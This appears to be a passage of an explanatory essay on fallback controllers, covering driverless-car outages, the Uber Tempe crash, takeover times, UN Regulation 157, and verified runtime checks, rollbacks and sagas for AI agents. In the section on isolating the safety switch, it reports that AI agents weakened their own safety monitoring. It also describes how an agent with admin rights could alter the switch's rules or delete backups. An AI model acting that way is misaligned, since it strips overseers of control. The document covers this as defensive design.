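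A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten remote assistants can each answer one request a minute. Cars rarely wait long if eight requests arrive each minute, but if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last in line will not get an answer for 12 minutes. Waymo had set up its confirmation procedure during its early deployment and says it worked in smaller outages.

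### Stops that are safe only one at a time

A single car that waits at a dark junction causes a nuisance. A street full of them can stop an ambulance. Let $T$ contain the stopped positions that are acceptable for one car while other traffic keeps moving, and let $S_{\text{city}}$ contain the arrangements of all $N$ cars that leave the streets usable. Then

$$x_1, \dots, x_N \in T \quad\text{does not imply}\quad (x_1,\dots,x_N) \in S_{\text{city}}.$$

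On a street with two lanes in each direction, a fire engine can get around one stopped car, but two stopped side by side may block it. Each car's check would still pass, because it assumes the other car's lane is open.

Tests of individual cars are unlikely to reveal the risk of many cars stopping at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each spends 0.1% of its time stopped in a traffic lane. On average, one car is stopped at any moment. If the stops were independent, the chance of finding ten or more cars stopped at once would be about one in ten million. But the stops are not independent, because the cars run the same software and a power cut gives many of them the same problem in the same minute. People can also stop the cars deliberately, as activists did in San Francisco in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

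The remedy is to check the fleet as a whole before sending out another car. The company would ask whether it could still clear the streets if the power failed across the city at that moment. With the ten assistants above and a maximum wait of five minutes, it could allow at most 50 cars to need an answer at once. It could raise that limit by hiring more staff, making the cars ask less often, or having them wait at the kerb instead of in the lane.

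Waymo did some of this during the power cut. It suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves so they would not obstruct emergency vehicles. It has since been giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency planning and further training for first responders.

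Fewer requests for help will shorten the queue, but the car will then act more often on its own estimate of the state, as Cruise's car did when it pulled over without waiting for the remote staff. The two cases can be reconciled because a dark signal in a known outage is familiar, while an unidentified object under the car is not. A company that cuts requests across the board to relieve its staff would ignore this difference. It would do better to answer urgent requests first.

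### California's new rules

Until 2026, California's DMV learned about stranded cars mainly from social media and the news. Its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 changed both how the DMV learns about stranded cars and what sanctions it can impose. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit how many cars a company operates, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive.

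Manufacturers must also describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and report every "vehicle immobilization" with details that a single-car definition of safety leaves out. According to the California State Assembly paper, each report must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars of the same make were stuck at the same time.

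The reports may still miss much of what happened in December. An immobilization is a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says this includes help from a remote driver. Read literally, the definition excludes a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on by itself, although the Assembly's paper gives the power cut as an example of immobilization. A limit on how long a car may block a lane, whatever ends the wait, would cover such stops.

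The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an area closed to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Such an order covers many cars at once, as the December event required, but it works only if they can still move. In another power cut, they would have to leave through junctions where the traffic lights were out.

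## Human drivers as the fallback

Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for advice, but many other automated cars rely on the person in the driver's seat to handle problems. That person's role depends on the car's SAE level of automation. In a Level 2 car, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. In a Level 3 car, often called "eyes-off", the driver may watch a film but has to take over when prompted.

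Both arrangements reverse the one in the F-16, where a computer rescues the pilot. Every earlier proof required a limit on how long the fallback takes to act, and neither arrangement has one. At 130 km/h a car covers about 361 m in ten seconds, and a driver who is distracted, confused or asleep may take longer than that to respond, or never respond.

### Why the response time needs a limit

The stopping-distance formula used earlier, $v\tau + v^2/2b$, also applies when a driver brakes after a delay of $\tau$ seconds. At 130 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 118 m to stop if the driver responds after one second and 443 m if the driver responds after ten. A proof has to use the longest delay that could occur.

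*If there is no longest delay, the person adds nothing to the guarantee.* Let $R_\tau$ be the set of states from which the machine stays safe if the primary controller runs it for $\tau$ seconds and the person then takes over. If any delay is possible, the recoverable set is

$$R = \bigcap_{\tau \ge 0} R_\tau.$$

Take any state in $R$ and any later time $t$. The state belongs to $R_\tau$ for some $\tau$ longer than $t$, so the machine is still safe at time $t$ when only the primary controller has acted. This holds for every $t$, so the primary controller alone keeps the machine safe for ever. ∎

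Engineers would therefore have to prove that the primary controller is safe by itself, which a fallback is supposed to make unnecessary. A person who usually responds may still prevent many crashes, but engineers can learn how many only from experiments and driving records.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

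| Time before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the same two paths |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
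| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The sensors had tracked her throughout, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

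Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. If it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

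Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. The limits let braking build up by only 5 m/s² each second, to a maximum of 7 m/s². A rough calculation shows that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² each second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

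### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo already had a simpler automatic fallback. Its factory-fitted system could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

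Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which favours its own product. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

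A Simplex designer would have kept Volvo's simpler system as the fallback for Uber's experimental one. Uber had instead turned Volvo's system off during automated driving and relied on the operator. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. It then left Volvo's system on during automated driving.

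### Automation complacency

A camera inside the car recorded the operator's gaze. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A video service's records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it.

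An attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in clear view under the streetlights. According to the NTSB, hard braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car short of her. That estimate seems cautious, because the calculation appears to subtract the car's full stopping time of 2.1 seconds. While stopping, a car travels only half as far as it would at constant speed, so the driver would have had almost a second longer to start braking.

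The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that her distraction was typical of *automation complacency*, people's tendency to pay too little attention to an automated system that rarely fails. It concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

The operator in the Tempe crash seriously breached Uber's rules by watching television at the wheel, but misconduct was not limited to one employee. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, who might have noticed the pedestrian or the phone.

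Complacency can make a human fallback, unlike an automatic one, less reliable as the primary controller improves. Suppose a system has an emergency once every 10 hours and its operator misses 1% of them, causing one crash every 1,000 hours. If engineers reduce emergencies to one every 100 hours but the operator then misses 10% of them, the crash rate stays the same.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. The lower speed helps even if attention does not improve, because it shortens both the reaction distance and the braking distance.

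### How long drivers take to respond

Unlike the Tempe operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, a Level 3 driver does not have to watch it, so the time between a takeover request and the driver's response matters more. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a request, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to take control.

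The 520 average times in those studies had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so even the fastest group averaged more than three times the 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact in Tempe. The standard deviation measures variation between group averages, and individual drivers vary more. Times also tended to vary more within groups that had longer averages.

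The table shows how particular conditions changed the average within the same study. The results for closed eyes, traffic and audible alerts each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
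| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

Drivers given more time took longer to take control, so part of the delay is a choice. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. The longest average delay came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The effect of practice is more worrying, because most of the studies tested each participant more than once, whereas a driver who rarely gets a takeover request may face each one almost as a beginner.

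None of these figures is an upper limit on response time. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, and nearly all the experiments took place in simulators with volunteers who knew they were in a study. Even if all 4,556 participants had responded in time, that would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,500, with 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues warn that rare extremes, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, determine crash risk, and that their analysis cannot establish how much warning is safe.

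Takeover time also measures only when a driver first acts. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may not yet know which lane is free. Several of the studies found that drivers under time pressure or mental strain responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of a bad takeover, and a designer who optimises for it could make handovers worse.

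### What the car must do if nobody answers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for eyes-off driving. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The original version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force from January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

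When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, the regulation requires the following:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, and continues to drive itself.
2. It makes the request more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre* that brings it to a stop. It may not start this until at least ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure.
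4. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on.

At 130 km/h the car travels 361 m during the ten-second wait and another 163 m while braking, or 524 m in all. The system must keep the car safe for that whole distance without help. If a handover is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the system must request it early enough for the car to stop before reaching that point.

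An obstacle may appear much closer than that. The long-range radar on Uber's car could detect objects up to 180 m ahead, a distance a car covers in five seconds at 130 km/h. The regulation therefore requires the car to avoid an imminent collision without relying on the driver, by braking as hard as necessary or swerving if appropriate.

The car also has to monitor whether the driver is able to respond. It makes a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it makes a transition demand.

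Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that he is available. If the car uses the longest permitted intervals and begins stopping as soon as the ten-second wait ends, it comes to rest 64 seconds after he falls asleep, having travelled about 2.1 km. This is acceptable only because the system is still driving during that time. The guarantee depends on the automatic stop, which the driver can avoid by responding.

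Two weaknesses remain. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin to stop immediately, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the system might no longer meet its requirements, so the driver may be the only fallback. The car may also stop in its own lane if it can't reach a better place, and a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard even in a minimal risk condition.

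### Carmakers retreat from eyes-off driving

By late 2026, the rules for eyes-off cars were in place, but some manufacturers that had invested in the technology were withdrawing. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, though it is still developing the technology. The Ukrainian car site Auto24 reports in *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* that Mercedes has paused Level 3 on new cars in the United States because the system was too limited for real conditions.

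Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, but never put it on sale. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes this to cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand. It adds that an eyes-off car shifts some responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer, which then has to pay for more testing and backup equipment and faces greater legal risk.

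These reasons are mostly commercial, and none of the reports describes drivers failing to take over in time. But the effect on safety depends on what replaces Level 3. All three companies are moving towards more capable Level 2 systems, which work in more places and require the driver to supervise constantly. These systems fall under a separate UN regulation, No. 171. When a Level 2 system handles nearly every journey without trouble, the driver has little to do, and complacency develops under those conditions. Regulators have also turned to cars that need no driver, and a UN forum adopted global rules for them in June 2026.

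### What a person can add

It makes sense for designers to keep a person involved because people can handle situations nobody anticipated. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing mid-block, but any driver would have understood what the woman was doing. A driver can follow a police officer's hand signals around a crash, or decide that a flooded road is too deep to cross.

Uber's records partly support this argument. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the same operator that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. She was an effective fallback when she had a clear request and enough time. On another occasion, an oncoming vehicle entered a test car's lane, and the operator steered away and hit a parked car. That may have prevented a worse collision, but it also shows that a hurried takeover can end in a crash. The NTSB report counts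 crashes involving Uber's test cars but not takeovers that prevented crashes, so it cannot show how often operators succeeded.

The evidence supports relying on people for problems that leave time to think, but gives little support for relying on them to notice a rare failure and correct it within a second or two. The argument about unforeseen situations also depends on the person recognising the situation, and in Tempe the operator was not looking.

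One can tell whether a person is the only fallback by asking what happens if that person does nothing. Uber's car would have slowed gently and hit the pedestrian. A car that meets Regulation No. 157 would stop, perhaps in an awkward place. Its driver can improve the outcome by steering to an exit or continuing the journey, but the guarantee does not depend on how quickly the driver acts.

Some newer systems make this kind of help easier. King (2026) writes in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* that Mercedes's supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, lets the driver nudge the car through situations that would confuse other systems. The driver provides judgement while the car keeps steering and braking. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver also has to catch its mistakes.

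Even with an automatic fallback, a driver can make things worse by taking over badly, for example by waking in alarm and wrenching the wheel during a controlled stop. Regulation No. 157 reduces this risk by requiring the car to check that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver who only takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over gets control only if the car confirms that they are attentive, and the force needed to override the steering varies with their attentiveness. A driver can look at the road without understanding the situation, so during an emergency manoeuvre the car may also delay handing over until the danger of a collision has passed.

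## Proposals for verified fallbacks on AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a database command or sending an email, and software tools to carry them out. The fallback for many agents, as for a supervised self-driving car, is a person who is meant to notice mistakes in time. Some researchers want to give AI systems a verified fallback instead, so that safety would not depend on that person or the model.

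*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest proposal, which is that safety-critical AI systems should carry a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

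Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the world model looks inaccurate. Disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they add a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has fewer requirements to meet than the main system. It also relies on weaker assumptions about the road, because it takes over when the stronger ones may have failed.

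They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. It is also 37% over a hundred consecutive approvals of 10 steps each. Shorter approvals make each proof easier, but they reduce the total risk only if someone finds the model's errors between approvals.

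### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme to develop such guarantees. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, includes Black-Box Simplex as one option. Before every action, a verifier would try to certify that a backup controller could very likely still reach a safe state afterwards. If the certification failed or ran out of time, the backup would take over, relying on the certificate from the previous step. Safety follows by the usual induction, except that each certificate allows a small risk of failure, and these risks accumulate.

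Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood and could predict, such as balancing an electricity grid. He also wanted each to have an existing controller for comparison. That controller might also serve as the fallback, as the Boeing 747's control laws did on the 777.

Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that part into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents.

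Ammann's new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, still describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified together, but as something the programme may reach once its tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind such safeguards. ARIA dropped the funding round that would have tested verified fallbacks most directly, so none of this is evidence against them.

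### Enforcing rules while an agent runs

Other researchers have built checks for existing language models. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent tries to pay more than a set amount, the program asks the user to confirm. *AutoSpec* (2026) learns rules from examples of agents' actions instead of relying on people to write them all.

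Some rules concern the order of actions, such as "back up a table before deleting rows from it". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Agent-C, a program that translates such rules into logical formulas. It applies them as the model writes each action, so the model cannot produce an action that breaks a rule.

The researchers compared Agent-C with existing guardrails on several benchmarks, using models from small open-weight ones to frontier models. In these tests, agents using Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of cases and caused no harm. They also did at least as well on their tasks as agents with the other guardrails.

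The method should produce full compliance, so the more informative result is that the agents could still do their work. The absence of harm depends on whether the rules covered every harmful action in the benchmarks. The paper also shows that language models can write the formal rules from a policy in ordinary language. That saves work, but Agent-C would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

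Blocking an action leaves everything as it is. This is enough if the current state is safe to stay in, but it may not be safe halfway through a task.

### A database task, part by part

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge 1,000 pairs of duplicate customer records. For each pair, the agent moves the orders and store credit to one record, deletes the other, and emails the customer a new account number.

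The state includes the contents of the database, which a computer can read exactly, without the sensor errors that affect a car. But it also includes emails already sent, data copied to other systems and anything else the agent can change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's information from its effects on the world. Engineers can always reset that information by deleting part of the text the agent is working from, but this does not undo its actions.

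The company can define the safe set with rules such as "every order belongs to an existing customer" and "the total store credit stays the same". These rules prevent lost orders and missing credit, but they do not establish that two records for Maria Lopez belong to the same person. If the agent merges the records of two different people, the database still satisfies every rule, but one customer can read the other's orders.

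The fallback is to undo the changes. Databases can group changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. The database can undo a transaction, or *roll it back*, until it is *committed*, or made permanent. With suitable settings, other users cannot see the changes before the commit, so nobody acts on them. A rollback is a good fallback controller because it is simple and does not depend on the model's reasoning.

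The terminal set contains states with no half-finished merges. Stopping the agent does not guarantee that it ends in one of these states, just as stopping a car does not guarantee that it is out of the way. If the agent deletes the old record before moving the store credit and then stops, the customer loses the credit. If the whole merge is one transaction, the database restores the old record when the agent stops partway through.

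The switch is a separate program that holds the database password and receives the agent's commands. It allows changes only inside a transaction and commits the transaction only if the result satisfies the rules. Otherwise it rolls the changes back.

### Undoing a longer task

A single transaction usually cannot cover a task that runs for days or involves several companies' systems. The standard alternative is a *saga*, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a series of small transactions, each paired with a *compensating action* that undoes its effects.

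Let $T_k$ be the $k$th step, $C_k$ its compensating action and $x_k$ the state after $k$ steps. Suppose the switch allows a step only if

$$C_k(T_k(x_{k-1})) = x_{k-1}.$$

Running $C_k, C_{k-1}, \dots, C_1$ then returns the system to $x_0$, because each action restores the state that preceded its step. The task can therefore stop after any step and return to its initial state.

This is weaker than a rollback because each step takes effect immediately. The theorem behind Simplex requires the system to be safe at all times, so every intermediate state must be acceptable. If the agent enters a wrong address and corrects it an hour later, the warehouse may already have sent a parcel there.

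The equation also assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If the agent changes a customer's address and the customer then enters a newer one, restoring the original would erase the customer's correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

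The compensating action often has to be prepared in advance. Once a command deletes a database, for example, the information needed to rebuild it is gone. Every tool in *CoAgent* (2026) therefore has three parts. The first saves what the undo step will need, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it.

*SagaLLM* (2025) also uses compensating actions, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* notes that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose them and their inputs. The model may choose wrongly, so the fallback is unverified. As in Black-Box Simplex, an unverified fallback is acceptable if the switch checks each compensating action, for example by running the step and its reversal on a copy of the data. Many agents cannot undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

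A good compensating action can still go wrong if the agent does not know whether the original step happened. Suppose it requests a refund and the connection fails. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message does not prove that the request had no effect. Trying again could pay the customer twice, while giving up could leave them unpaid. The next action has to be safe in both cases, as with the Cruise car that did not know where the pedestrian was. Trying again is safe if the payment service recognises and ignores repeated requests. The company cannot create that protection by keeping its own record of requests, because the service has to recognise the repeat.

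### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions have no effective fallback:

| Action | Possible response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Uncommitted database change | Roll it back |
| Committed change with a prepared reversal | Reverse it, unless someone has changed or acted on the data |
| Email to a customer | Send a correction |
| Leaked file | Limit further damage |

Papers differ on whether a sent email can be remedied. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies a mistaken notification as compensatable because a cancellation message can follow it. *CoAgent* classifies external email as unrecoverable. *CoAgent*'s classification is better for a safety proof, because the recipient may act on the mistaken notification before the cancellation arrives.

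The switch can safely allow an irreversible action only if the result is permanently acceptable. Before allowing an email to be sent, it therefore has to check that the email is correct and going to the right person, which is much harder than checking that a change can be undone.

The company can make such mistakes less likely by leaving irreversible steps until last. The agent writes its emails to a queue, and another program sends them after someone has checked the merges. If the company discovers after 600 merges that the agent has gone wrong, it can delete the 600 unsent emails. *CoAgent* similarly holds back unrecoverable actions until the agents ahead in its ordering have committed their work, and the *Five-Plane* design requires explicit authorisation for such actions.

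Leaks are harder to stop because the agent may reveal a file's contents without sending the file, for instance by including customer details in a web search. The company can prevent this by cutting off outside connections while the agent has access to private data, though this also blocks harmless searches.

### Keeping the agent away from the switch

All these designs assume that the primary controller cannot affect the switch. An agent with administrator rights might be able to change the switch's rules, delete the backups or read the password. The switch therefore needs its own account and preferably its own machine, much as later Simplex designs moved the trusted parts to a separate chip. OpenAI reported in October that agents using its models had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

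Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, proposes rules for the model itself. It would require models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than break a rule. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027.

A model that follows these rules would need the fallback less often, but the safety proof must hold even if the model breaks them. Shutdown can also be unsafe even when the model accepts it. If an agent stops halfway through a merge, the database still has to roll the merge back.

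### Whether this can work for open-ended tasks

Supporters argue that many useful tasks are already narrow enough for guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers. They also argue that a whole system can have a clear specification even if its parts do not. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody has a complete definition of correct object recognition.

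They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument for fallbacks is weaker than it seems, because an agent can succeed at most of its plans by predicting what usually happens, whereas a safety proof requires a limit on the worst that could happen.

Some researchers think language-model agents differ too much from the machines Simplex was designed for. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the use of such methods on these agents an open question, because the agents' failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or ordinary programming errors. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways such an agent might fail,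 and that no single layer of enforcement is enough.

The Simplex proof assumes nothing about how the primary controller works, so the variety of failures is not a problem in itself. But the proof requires a description of the state and of which states are safe, and nobody has agreed on either for open-ended work. If the company asks its agent to "improve customer relations", the relevant state includes what thousands of people believe about the company, which a rollback cannot restore.

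*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a system that reviews agents' proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible is only probabilistic. In the customer database, the switch could likewise guarantee that no order loses its customer, but the agent, or a person checking its work, would still have to decide whether two records belong to the same Maria Lopez.
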